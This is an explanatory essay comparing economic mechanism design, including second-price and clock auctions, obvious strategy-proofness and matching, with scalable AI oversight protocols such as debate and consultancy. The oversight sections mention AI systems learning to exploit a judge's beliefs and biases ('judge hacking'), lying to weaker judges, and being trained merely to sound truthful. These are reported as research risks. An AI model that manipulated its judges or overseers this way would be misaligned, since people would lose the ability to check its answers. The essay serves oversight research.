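# Whether simple, easily verified mechanisms suit AI oversight better than complex ones

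## Mechanisms, honest play and the problem of checking a stronger AI

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the actions of several participants into an outcome, designed with their incentives in mind. Auctions, elections and the clearinghouses that place medical graduates in hospitals are all mechanisms. Their designers usually want each participant to reveal something only that participant knows, such as what an object is worth to them, so they look for rules under which participants do best by telling the truth. AI safety researchers similarly want accurate answers from AI systems that may know more than their human supervisors. To get them, they have proposed a number of oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which people, often with help from AI systems, judge or correct an AI system's work.

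Economists have found that participants often don't notice when a mechanism makes honesty their best policy, and have worked out criteria for mechanisms in which this is easy to notice. It is much less clear whether designers of oversight protocols should want the same kind of simplicity.

### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

A mechanism is incentive-compatible when honest behaviour is in each participant's own interest, under a stated assumption about how the others behave. The assumption may be strong, for instance that everyone else is honest too. A dominant strategy needs no such assumption, because it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other participants do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when every participant has a dominant strategy, which is usually honest reporting. Usage varies a little, and Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite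 Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, use "incentive compatible" only for mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

The sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid is not strategy-proof. Someone who values an object at $3.50 and bids $3.50 gains nothing by winning. She does better to bid less, by an amount that depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Her own bid then determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays.

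Suppose she may bid any amount. If she wins, she gains $3.50 minus the highest rival bid, and if she loses, she gains nothing. If she bids $5 instead of an honest $3.50, she still wins at the same price when the highest rival bid is below $3.50, and still loses when it is above $5. The result changes only when the highest rival bid is between those amounts, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. If she bids $2, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $2 and $3.50, and then she loses an object she could have bought at a profit. The same argument works for any other bid above or below her value. A tie at exactly $3.50 doesn't matter because she gains nothing by winning at that price.

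| Highest rival bid | She bids $2 | She bids $3.50 | She bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | gains $2.50 | gains $2.50 | gains $2.50 |
| $3 | gains nothing | gains $0.50 | gains $0.50 |
| $4 | gains nothing | gains nothing | loses $0.50 |
| $6 | gains nothing | gains nothing | gains nothing |

No other bid beats $3.50 in any row. Small changes to the rules can change the dominant bid, though. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) works through a version in which the same bidder, who values the item at $3.50, must bid in whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. The bidder's dominant bid is then $4, because a bid of $3 would forfeit a profitable purchase whenever the highest rival bid was also $3.

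Going through the table row by row is an example of contingent reasoning, which means finding the best choice by comparing the options separately for each thing others might do. The reasoning is short, but a bidder who skips it can easily conclude that a higher bid improves her chances and costs her nothing, since she won't have to pay the amount she bids.

### Incentives that participants miss

Early theorists had little reason to worry about such a bidder. Li (2024) recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that they treated mechanisms as metaphors for the whole economy. Leonid Hurwicz pictured everyone in an economy sitting at a console of dials, with the combined settings determining who traded what. People didn't have to understand the console because they would never use it. That changed in the 1990s, when economists began to write the rules of actual spectrum auctions and rebuilt the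 clearinghouse for American medical graduates. Participants in these mechanisms had to read the rules and decide what to do.

Many participants decide badly even when a mechanism makes honesty their best strategy. Laboratory subjects in second-price auctions often bid far from their values, even with practice. In Hungary and Israel, some applicants to degree programmes have ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one. Yet people do much better in an auction with a steadily rising price, which is theoretically equivalent to the second-price auction. Li (2015) argued in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that the benefits of dominant strategies largely depend on participants understanding that they have them, and offered a formal test of which mechanisms make this easy. This gave economists a new way to judge a mechanism, by whether its participants can recognise its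 incentives.

The question comes up again in matching, where the rules assign applicants to institutions without prices. Under serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a fixed order, and each receives her favourite among the institutions still available. Under deferred acceptance, applicants propose to institutions in order of preference. Each institution provisionally holds the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who then propose elsewhere. The matches become final when the proposals stop.

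Both procedures are strategy-proof for the applicants, but this is obvious only in serial dictatorship. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) explains that an applicant cannot influence which institutions remain when her turn comes, and an honest ranking gets her the one she likes best. Reaching the same conclusion from the usual description of deferred acceptance takes a technical proof. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which many people learned to calculate the outcome of deferred acceptance correctly but still did not grasp that honest ranking was best. A claim that a protocol is "easy to understand" therefore needs to specify whether it is easy to understand how the protocol works or why honesty is the best strategy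 in it.

### Work too long or too hard to judge

The simplest way to supervise an AI system is to have people rate its outputs. Developers have trained language models on such ratings for years, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, the method trains models merely to sound truthful.

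*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks and can easily judge others that they can't perform, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In a third group, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided, so neither demonstration nor rating is enough.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of this last kind, a research project in which an AI agent carries out a quantitative study in the social sciences. The agent faces many decisions, each with several plausible options. It must also respect unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate directly.

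Direct checking also fails when AI produces more than people can review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output goes beyond what experts can understand. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the strain. It followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later had to undo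 changes stayed flat, so the study shows that reviewers paid less attention to each change, but not that the code got worse. It also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

Scalable oversight is oversight meant to keep working when the AI system is more capable than the people judging it. One approach is to improve the judges, with better training or with interfaces that direct them to the important decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) rates such measures as probably insufficient, because human judgement has limits that no interface removes. As an alternative, it discusses a protocol that splits a hard task into parts people can check, then combines their verdicts to judge the whole. It has reservations about this too, because the parts will still call for judgement and existing protocols have no way to recombine answers that are uncertain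 and correlated. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the choice between protocols is still largely open.

### Debate and consultancy

The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim before a weaker judge. In the basic version of Irving and colleagues, both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning.

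"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, ignoring other points about beaches or the weather, until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

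A mathematical example shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could never answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge could never count them, but Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

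Irving and colleagues generalise the point with a theorem about a judge that can run only fast algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length. The judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by inspecting a proposed answer directly. With a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a believed-to-be far larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

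Debate is a mechanism in the economists' sense, but unlike Vickrey's auction, its case for honesty rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever neither could do better by changing strategy alone. This assumes that the opponent can find the flaw in a lie and that the judge will recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. A bidder in a second-price auction needs no such assumptions about her rivals, and the auctioneer only has to compare numbers. Some newer debate protocols, including one by Li and colleagues, aim to make honesty a dominant strategy for debaters too.

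Researchers usually compare debate with a simpler protocol called consultancy, in which one AI system advises a judge, who can question it, and no second system argues against it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline, and had the consultant defend the correct answer in half of the sessions and a wrong one in the other half. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single expert may be misleading the person who rates it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares the two protocols with weaker language models as judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses both people and models as judges. These comparisons directly test whether a second debater is worth the added complexity.

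### Who has to understand the protocol

Economists now think ease of understanding should guide the choice between auctions. Whether it should also guide the choice between oversight protocols depends on which of three parties has to understand the protocol.

The AI systems in the protocol correspond most closely to the bidders. A proof that honesty is a debater's best strategy is of little use if the debater does not discover that honesty wins. But the correspondence is loose, because some people take part in a school match or a large auction only once and can't learn from experience, whereas a debater in training plays repeatedly and might settle into honest play without recognising anything about the rules.

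Vickrey's auction has no real counterpart to the judge, the person or weaker model whose verdict decides the outcome. Judges need to follow enough of an exchange to rule correctly, and they have prior beliefs and biases. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit those beliefs and biases, a failure researchers call judge hacking. A protocol could give the debaters perfectly clear incentives and still require more than the judge can do.

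An auditor outside the protocol, such as a regulator, must also decide whether to trust its guarantee. Designers can be wrong about their own mechanisms. The organizers of the American medical match once told students that honest ranking was in their interest when the algorithm made this false, and Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes that both were genuine mistakes, and an auditor who relied on the designers' word would have approved both mechanisms.

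## Obvious strategy-proofness and rival definitions of a simple mechanism

In Vickrey's auction, a bidder who values the object at $3.50 does best to bid $3.50, but to see this she has to consider the possible rival bids case by case. Li proposed a test to identify mechanisms that spare participants this work, because they only need to compare the worst result of following the recommended strategy with the best result of abandoning it. Other economists have since proposed stricter tests, looser ones, and some that concern a different kind of difficulty.

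### The worst case against the best case

Li compares two strategies at their earliest points of departure. These are the decisions where the strategies first prescribe different actions, and which the participant could reach under either strategy. A sealed-bid auction has only one such point, when the participant bids. A mechanism with several rounds can have more, because where two strategies first differ may depend on what the other participants have done.

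Let u(S, c) be a participant's payoff from strategy S in contingency c, where a contingency is a complete account of what everyone else does, including any moves of chance. S is dominant if, for every alternative S′ and every contingency c,

*u(S, c) ≥ u(S′, c).*

S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point of departure between the two,

*min u(S, c) ≥ max u(S′, c′),*

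where c and c′ range separately over all the contingencies in which play reaches that point. Ordinary dominance compares the two strategies in the same contingency. Obvious dominance gives S the worst luck still possible at that point and gives S′ the best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) when every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

Honest bidding in the sealed-bid auction fails the test. If the bidder bids her true value of $3.50, the worst outcome is that she loses and gains nothing. If she bids $5, the best outcome is that nobody else bids and she wins for free, gaining $3.50. An honest bid would also have won for free in that case, but the test doesn't take this into account. Honesty also fails against a bid of ten cents, which would win for free too if nobody else bid. The test therefore doesn't explain why experimental subjects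 tend to bid too high rather than too low.

Now suppose the auctioneer sells the same object through an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises. In a simple version, each remaining bidder in turn must either raise her bid by a dollar or leave for good. The last one left wins and pays her last bid. The honest strategy for the bidder who values the object at $3.50 is to go up to $3 and then leave.

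When she decides whether to bid $2, the honest strategy will end with her winning at $2 or $3 or, at worst, getting nothing. The only way to depart from the strategy is to leave now, which also gets her nothing. When she decides whether to bid $4, the honest strategy is to leave with nothing. If she stays, she either wins at a loss or leaves later with nothing. At each decision the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of departing, so the auction is OSP.

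The price at which a bidder leaves an ascending auction plays the same role as a sealed bid in a second-price auction, but only the ascending auction is OSP. The property therefore depends on the order in which people move and what they know when they move. Economists often simplify their analysis by assuming that participants report all their private information at once, because a mechanism of that form can usually reproduce the outcomes of any other. However, switching to that form can eliminate obvious dominance.

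Serial dictatorship shows the same split. An applicant who picks in person has an obviously dominant choice, her favourite. If applicants must instead submit ranked lists without knowing their position in the queue, honesty is still dominant but not obviously so, because an honest list might get an applicant her third choice, while a list with her second choice on top might get her the second.

Li also showed that when each participant ends up either in or out, as in winning or losing an auction, every OSP mechanism is essentially a "personal-clock auction". Roughly, each participant repeatedly chooses between a sure outcome, such as leaving with nothing, and a tentative deal whose terms get steadily worse for her. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li adds that the ascending auction is the only OSP format if the object must go to a bidder who values it most and only the winner pays.

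OSP mechanisms also ensure that no group of participants can all gain by departing from honesty together. If a group could, then at the point where its first member departs, one possible result of departing would be strictly better for her than one possible result of honesty. The best result of departing would then be better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty would not be obviously dominant.

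For the designer, finding an OSP mechanism is about as hard as finding a strategy-proof one. Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given outcome rule has an OSP mechanism, and whether it has a strategy-proof one. If the rule is given as a full table of outcomes, a computer can answer both questions in time that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. If it is compressed into a logical circuit, both questions are co-NP-complete, so a fast general method for either would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

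### What a bidder can recognise and an auctioneer can promise

In the final version of the paper on obvious strategy-proofness, published in 2017, Li gave two theorems as further reasons to care about the definition.

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that a participant who cannot reason contingently could confuse with the real one. Such a participant knows which decisions she may face, what she may do at each, and which outcomes could follow, but she doesn't know how those outcomes depend on other people's moves. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and knows that playing Left leads to A or C and playing Right leads to B or D. Under one set of rules, the other player's move leaves her choosing either between A and B or between C and D, and Left is dominant. Under another set, it leaves her choosing either between A and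 D or between C and B, and Left is a mistake when the choice is between C and B. Her knowledge fits both sets of rules, so she can't tell whether Left is dominant.

In a sealed-bid auction, she might confuse Vickrey's rules with those of a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. But in a third-price auction against rival bids of $4 and $1, a bidder who values the item at $3.50 should bid $5, win, and pay $1. Unless she can rule out such an auction, she has no reason to trust that an honest bid is her best one. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, use decision theory to support the same definition. They weakened the standard axioms of rational choice to describe people who cannot reason state by state, and found that obviously dominant strategies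 are the ones that all such people prefer to any deviation.

Participants sometimes have only a partial description of a mechanism, but can still find it simple to play. The US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 spectrum auction, for example, included a stage that paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. Stations that would interfere with each other cannot share a channel, so the software had to check whether the stations staying on air would still fit into the available channels. This check was computationally hard, with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints, and Li notes that most stations lacked the computing power to check the algorithms. But each station only saw a series of falling offers, and at each one it could continue or quit and keep broadcasting. It could tell that it should continue while the offer exceeded the value of staying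 on air, even without knowing how the software set the next offer.

The other theorem concerns trust in the person running the mechanism. In Li's setup, a planner questions participants one at a time, in private, and then announces an outcome. A promise to a participant binds the planner only if she could, in some circumstances, catch the planner breaking it. Li calls such promises bilateral commitments and proves that they are enough to carry out an outcome rule exactly when the rule has an OSP mechanism.

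In Vickrey's auction, a dishonest auctioneer can overcharge the winner. Suppose the bidder bids her value of $3.50 and the best rival bid is $1. The auctioneer can claim that somebody bid $3.40 and charge her that. She can't check, and if she suspects the trick, she will want to bid less than her value. An auctioneer can also invent rivals in a clock auction and push the price up to $3, but staying in up to $3.50 is still her best strategy, whatever the auctioneer does out of sight.

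This protects only her incentives. She can still pay more than she would have in an honest auction, and the theorem does not assume that the planner wants to follow the intended rule. An auditor would have to check separately whether the right bidder won at the right price.

### How far ahead a participant has to plan

Li assumes that participants cannot think through other people's moves, yet can plan their own moves to the end of the game. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) relaxes the second assumption. Its participants plan only a limited number, k, of their own future moves, and may change the plan as they go. A participant judges an action by its worst result, supposing that she keeps to her plan for those k moves but might do anything after them. The action passes if this result is at least as good as the best result of any other action.

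The test is the same as obvious dominance when k is infinite, and it gets stricter as k gets smaller. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism one-step simple if participants can pass the test with k = 1, and strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP) if they can pass it with k = 0, without planning ahead.

The clock auction is one-step simple. A bidder who values the item at $3.50 and is deciding whether to bid $2 can plan to bid now and leave at her next turn. She will either win at $2, gaining $1.50, or leave with nothing, which is no worse than leaving at once. At her next turn, she reasons the same way about $3, so she bids again instead of leaving as planned. She leaves when the next bid is $4. By looking one move ahead each time, she plays the full optimal strategy.

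With k = 0 the argument fails. As far as she can foresee, she might go on to bid $7 and win, losing $3.50, so bidding $2 could turn out worse than leaving, which gets her nothing. But leaving doesn't pass either, because bidding $2 might gain her $1.50.

A posted price does pass. If a shop offers the object at $3, she can buy it and gain $0.50 or refuse and gain nothing, and no later move of hers can change the result. Pycia and Troyan show that every SOSP mechanism works much like this, with each participant making essentially one choice that matters, from a menu that may include prices. They suggest this explains why posted prices are so common.

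Stricter tests can leave the designer with fewer options. A seller who wants the object to go to whoever values it most can use a clock auction, but no SOSP mechanism achieves this when bidders' values can take at least three levels. Moving from OSP to one-step simplicity does not always remove options, though. In the in-or-out problems that Li studied, every outcome rule with an OSP mechanism also has a one-step simple one.

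Without money the difference is larger. Pycia and Troyan found that every OSP mechanism in such settings takes the form of what they call a millipede game. On each turn a participant can take one of several guaranteed outcomes and leave, or pass and hope for a better offer later. Serial dictatorship is the easiest example. The one-step test excludes millipede games in which a participant can tell that passing is right only by working backwards from moves far in the future.

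### Beliefs about beliefs

The definitions so far all refine strategy-proofness. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) studied mechanisms in which participants may have no dominant strategy, so that the best choice depends on what the others will do. (This is Jiangtao Li, not the Shengwu Li who defined obvious strategy-proofness.) They asked how deeply a participant would have to reason about what others think.

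Suppose a seller and a buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller wants to ask exactly what the buyer offers. To guess the offer, she has to guess what the buyer expects her to ask, which depends on what the buyer thinks she expects, and so on.

Suppose instead that the designer sets a maximum price of $5, the seller may lower it, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. The buyer has nothing to work out, since he should accept any price below his value. The seller needs a belief about that value and confidence that he will act sensibly, but she doesn't need to consider what he believes about her. If her cost is $1 and she believes he values the object at around $3.50, she might ask for $3.

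Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if, for any preferences and any belief about the others' preferences, each participant has a strategy that is a best response however the others play, as long as they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, so Vickrey's sealed-bid auction qualifies even though it fails Li's test. Strategic simplicity gives designers more flexibility than strategy-proofness. If a designer insists on dominant strategies, voluntary trade and no outside money, the buyer and seller can trade only at a price fixed in advance. If that price is $5, a seller with a cost of $1 and a buyer with a value of $3.50 won't trade, even though any price between $1 and $3.50 would benefit both.

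In voting, strategic simplicity also allows a procedure in which one committee member picks two options and the others choose between them by majority. With three or more options, requiring dominant strategies would leave only dictatorship. The looser standard of strategic simplicity might be relevant to designing oversight protocols, because the best strategy in basic debate may depend on how the opponent plays.

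### Degrees of simplicity

OSP is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't help a designer choose among options that all fail it. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, define a weaker test that lies between strategy-proofness and OSP. It sorts the contingencies into groups and compares the worst case with the best case only within each group. The test is the same as obvious dominance when all the contingencies are in one group, and the same as ordinary dominance when each has its own group. Honest bidding in Vickrey's auction would pass if the $3.50 bidder could sort the contingencies by the exact highest rival bid.

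Nagel and Saitto, in *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (forthcoming), rank all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning participants need to recognise their dominant strategy. Zhang gives a simplified version of the measure, which first merges a participant's consecutive decisions if she learns nothing relevant between them. At each decision, it then removes any action whose best result is no better than the worst result of another remaining action. The mechanism's complexity is the largest number of actions left at any decision of any participant.

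In the whole-dollar version of Vickrey's auction, the largest bid allowed is $7 and there is no sale if the top bids tie. For the bidder who values the item at $3.50, this procedure eliminates only the $0 bid, which can never win, and leaves seven others. In the clock version, she chooses only between staying and leaving, so at most two options remain.

The ranking agrees with OSP and SOSP where those apply, and it can distinguish between mechanisms that satisfy neither. Nagel and Saitto use it to compare auctions that sell several identical items and charge each winner according to the bids she displaces, an extension of Vickrey's pricing rule. They find the simplest of these is a rising-price format devised by the economist Lawrence Ausubel. A designer can use such comparisons to weigh simplicity against other aims.

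### Comparing neighbouring bids

Zhang doubts that comparing worst cases with best cases is the only way people can find a dominant strategy. They might also compare strategies that differ only slightly. (Linchen Zhang wrote this paper; Luyao Zhang is the coauthor of Levin.)

In the whole-dollar auction, the $3.50 bidder's dominant bid is $4. Comparing $4 directly with $7 means considering three cases, because the two bids lead to different results if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Comparing $4 with $5 takes only one case, a highest rival bid of $4, in which bidding $5 wins the auction but leaves her $0.50 worse off. Comparing $4 with $3 also takes one case, a highest rival bid of $3.

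The same holds for any two neighbouring bids. Raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes her payoff only if the highest rival bid is exactly b, and then by 3.50 − b. This is positive when b is $3 or less and negative when b is $4 or more. Whatever bid she starts from, she can improve it a dollar at a time until she reaches $4, without ever comparing two distant bids.

Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if every sequence of local improvements ends at a dominant strategy, wherever it starts. A local improvement is a switch to a neighbouring strategy that is at least as good in every contingency and better in some. If all strategies are neighbours of one another, the condition is just strategy-proofness, and it becomes stricter as each strategy has fewer neighbours.

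Zhang counts two ranked lists as neighbours if they differ by a swap of two adjacent entries. Under serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance, such a swap either leaves an applicant's place unchanged or moves her from one of the two places to the other, so she only needs to know which of them she prefers. Both procedures therefore meet the condition, provided that every swap could affect where she is placed.

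An applicant who knows too much about her position can get stuck with a flawed list that no swap of two adjacent entries would improve. Suppose she is second in line for four single places and prefers them in the order a, b, c, d, but has listed a, c, d, b. Only one place will be gone when her turn comes, so her last two entries can never matter, and swapping them gains her nothing. Either of the other two adjacent swaps would make the list worse. Yet if the first applicant takes a, she gets c when she could have had b.

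Zhang's idea offers a second explanation of why clock auctions are easier. At each price, the bidder decides whether to leave now or go one step further, which means comparing neighbouring bids. So if people play better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones, that alone does not show that obvious dominance is the reason.

### Chess, Sudoku and picking a number

Zhang uses three games to argue that tests like Li's can classify simple games as complex and complex games as simple. The table adds the two auctions for comparison.

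| Mechanism or game | OSP | SOSP | Neighbour comparisons lead to the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid second-price auction | no | no | yes |
| Ascending clock auction | yes | generally no | yes |
| Chess, for White, if White can force a win | yes | no | no |
| Sudoku with one solution | yes | yes | no |
| Pick-a-number game | no | no | yes |

In many chess positions, White can force a win. A winning strategy from such a position is obviously dominant by definition, because its worst result is a win and no departure from it can do better. Yet Li points out that strong players often miss the winning line, even in positions that computers have solved.

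Pycia and Troyan used chess to motivate their shorter planning horizons, which correctly exclude chess from the games that count as simple. White can make the right move and still lose by playing badly later, so a player who cannot plan many moves ahead has no guarantee that the move is right.

Comparing neighbouring strategies doesn't help White either, if neighbours are strategies that choose different moves in only one position. Suppose White's strategy blunders now and would blunder again in a position that can arise only after the correct move. White has to fix both blunders at once. Fixing only the second changes nothing, because play never reaches that position. Fixing only the first leads White into the second, which can turn a game that White would have won through Black's mistakes into one that White fails to win.

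Sudoku is a more serious problem, because a shorter planning horizon makes no difference. Suppose a solver fills in the whole grid in one go and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With no opponent and no element of chance, each filling has only one possible payoff, so the correct one passes the strictest test there is. The same is true if the solver enters one digit at a time, because the best possible payoff after a wrong digit is 0 and the worst after a right one is no lower. Sudoku also has the lowest possible complexity, 1, on Nagel and Saitto's measure. It is hard only because the solver has to find the right filling among a huge number of wrong ones. Comparing similar grids gives no guidance, since the payoff for a grid with two wrong cells is still 0 after the solver corrects one.

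The pick-a-number game shows the opposite error, in which an easy game is classed as complex. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Each should obviously choose 10, since raising her number by one always earns her one more. But the game is not OSP, because choosing 10 can pay as little as 10, when the other player chooses 0, while choosing 9 can pay as much as 209. On Nagel and Saitto's measure, the game is as complex as it could be, with all eleven numbers surviving.

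Zhang proves that spreading the choices over several rounds cannot make this game OSP. It could if each player received her own number plus only 1 times the other's. The players would take turns raising their numbers one step at a time, and a player who stopped could not resume. The multiplier doesn't affect what either player should do or why, so it is odd that it decides whether the game counts as simple.

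Zhang's own criterion classifies all three games correctly, but this depends on which strategies count as neighbours. Zhang takes the neighbours from the way a game presents its choices, which is reasonable, but players may not make the same comparisons. If every strategy were a neighbour of every other, chess and Sudoku would satisfy it too. The criterion also doesn't account for how hard each comparison is.

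The trouble with chess and Sudoku comes from an assumption in Li's first theorem that a participant who cannot reason contingently still knows every possible outcome of each of her strategies. This is a modest assumption in an auction, because the rules specify what can happen after each bid and the bidder knows her own value. In chess, the hard part is knowing that a strategy wins against every reply, and in Sudoku, knowing which filling gives a payoff of 1 means having solved the puzzle. OSP measures how much contingent reasoning someone needs to see that a strategy is best once she knows the possible outcomes of her strategies, not how hard it is to find the right move.

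A bidder in Vickrey's auction knows what her honest bid would be before she reads the rules. An AI system asked whether a long proof is correct may need to do a lot of work to find the honest answer. A protocol that passed Li's test would spare the system from reasoning about its opponent's possible replies, but the system would still have to do all of that work.

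## Whether people and AI models play better in simple mechanisms

If obvious strategy-proofness matters in practice, its effects should show up in auctions and school matches, where participants know the honest move from the start. Economists have tested this with people for about a decade, and more recently with language models.

### False rankings and bids

An outsider rarely knows what an applicant really prefers, so false rankings are hard to spot in real matching markets. The scholarship mistakes that Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) and Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) documented in Hungary and Israel are easier to spot. Li notes that the scholarships were worth thousands of euros, so these rankings are hard to read as honest. Some of the mistakes may have been harmless, since an applicant with no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by ranking it low.

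Rees-Jones (2018) also found misreporting in the American residency match, and ran an experiment on it with Skowronek. They recruited medical students who had recently used the match to settle where they would work, and paid them according to how well they did under the same algorithm. By Li's account, 23% still submitted a false ranking.

In second-price auctions, most mistakes are bids that are too high. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compiled results from human experiments as a benchmark for AI bidders. In one of their sources, a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% equal to it and 6% below.

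People make such mistakes even without rivals. Cason and Plott (2014) gave subjects a card worth exactly two dollars and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Subjects then sold the card at a randomly drawn price if they had asked for that much or less. Asking for two dollars is a dominant strategy, for the same reason that honest bidding is in Vickrey's auction. Yet Zhang reports that five in six subjects named some other price on their first decision.

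### Li's two comparisons

Li (2017) compared pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair had the same outcome rule, but only one was obviously strategy-proof (OSP). In the sealed-bid auction, about half the bids were honest and about 40% were too high. Bidders played better when the price rose on a clock.

Shah and colleagues put this experiment and a later one on a common scale, the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. They estimate 9.3% for sealed bids, 3.5% for a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave, and 5.8% for a clock auction that hides the exits. The uncertainty ranges for sealed bids and the clock auction with hidden exits overlap. The researchers had to use published summary statistics because the original bids were rarely available.

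The matching experiment compared two versions of serial dictatorship, one in which players choose in turn and one in which they submit ranked lists. Zhang reports that 93% of the games with turns ended in the outcome that honest play would produce, compared with 64% of the games with lists. The most common mistake in the lists was swapping the top two entries.

Both results fit Li's theory, but the formats differed in other ways too. In a clock auction, bidders consider one price at a time, and in Li's version they also saw their rivals drop out. When people pick in turn, each chooses from the objects still available and never has to rank those already taken.

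### A clock that bidders only watch

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated these changes by repeating Li's auction experiment with intermediate versions. In the passive clock version, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price clock, with each bidder dropping out automatically when the clock reached her bid. In another version, they bid live on the clock but did not see when their rivals dropped out. The full clock auction combined live bidding with visible exits.

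The passive clock has the same rules as the sealed-bid auction and is not OSP, so Li's theory predicts no improvement. Zhang reports that it nevertheless removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the sealed-bid auction and the full clock auction. Letting people bid live, the step that makes the auction OSP, removed a further 12% of the difference, but this effect was not statistically significant. Showing rivals' exits accounted for almost 40%.

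On these figures, obviousness explains only a small part of the clock's advantage. The 12% might have been larger if the clock display had not already been helping subjects, and a non-significant effect is not necessarily zero. Still, most of the improvement came from features that the definition of OSP leaves out.

It is less clear why watching a clock helps. Zhang suggests that it prompts people to compare neighbouring bids, but they may instead learn from seeing what happens to their own bids. The timing fits both explanations. Subjects with the passive clock improved about one round later than those who bid live, as they would if they had to see the clock once before it could influence them.

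Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also fitted models of how the subjects chose. Whenever there was a clock, even a passive one, the model that fit best described a person who decides at each price whether to go on. A model of someone weighing all possible bids at once fit better only in the auction without a clock.

The effect of seeing rivals drop out is stranger, because their exits don't change the best bid. Kagel and Levin (2009) found something similar in Ausubel's auction for several identical items. People bid most honestly in the version that showed rivals dropping out, even though showing this means honesty is no longer a dominant strategy and is best only if the others are honest too. Zhang attributes the effect of seeing exits in a clock auction to learning.

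Rewording the rules does not reliably help people play better. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas told bidders in a sealed-bid auction that their rivals' bids would set a price, and that their own bid would only determine whether they bought at that price. This description is close to a proof that honest bidding is best, but Zhang reports that it had no effect on honest bidding, though a similar description did help in a voting mechanism.

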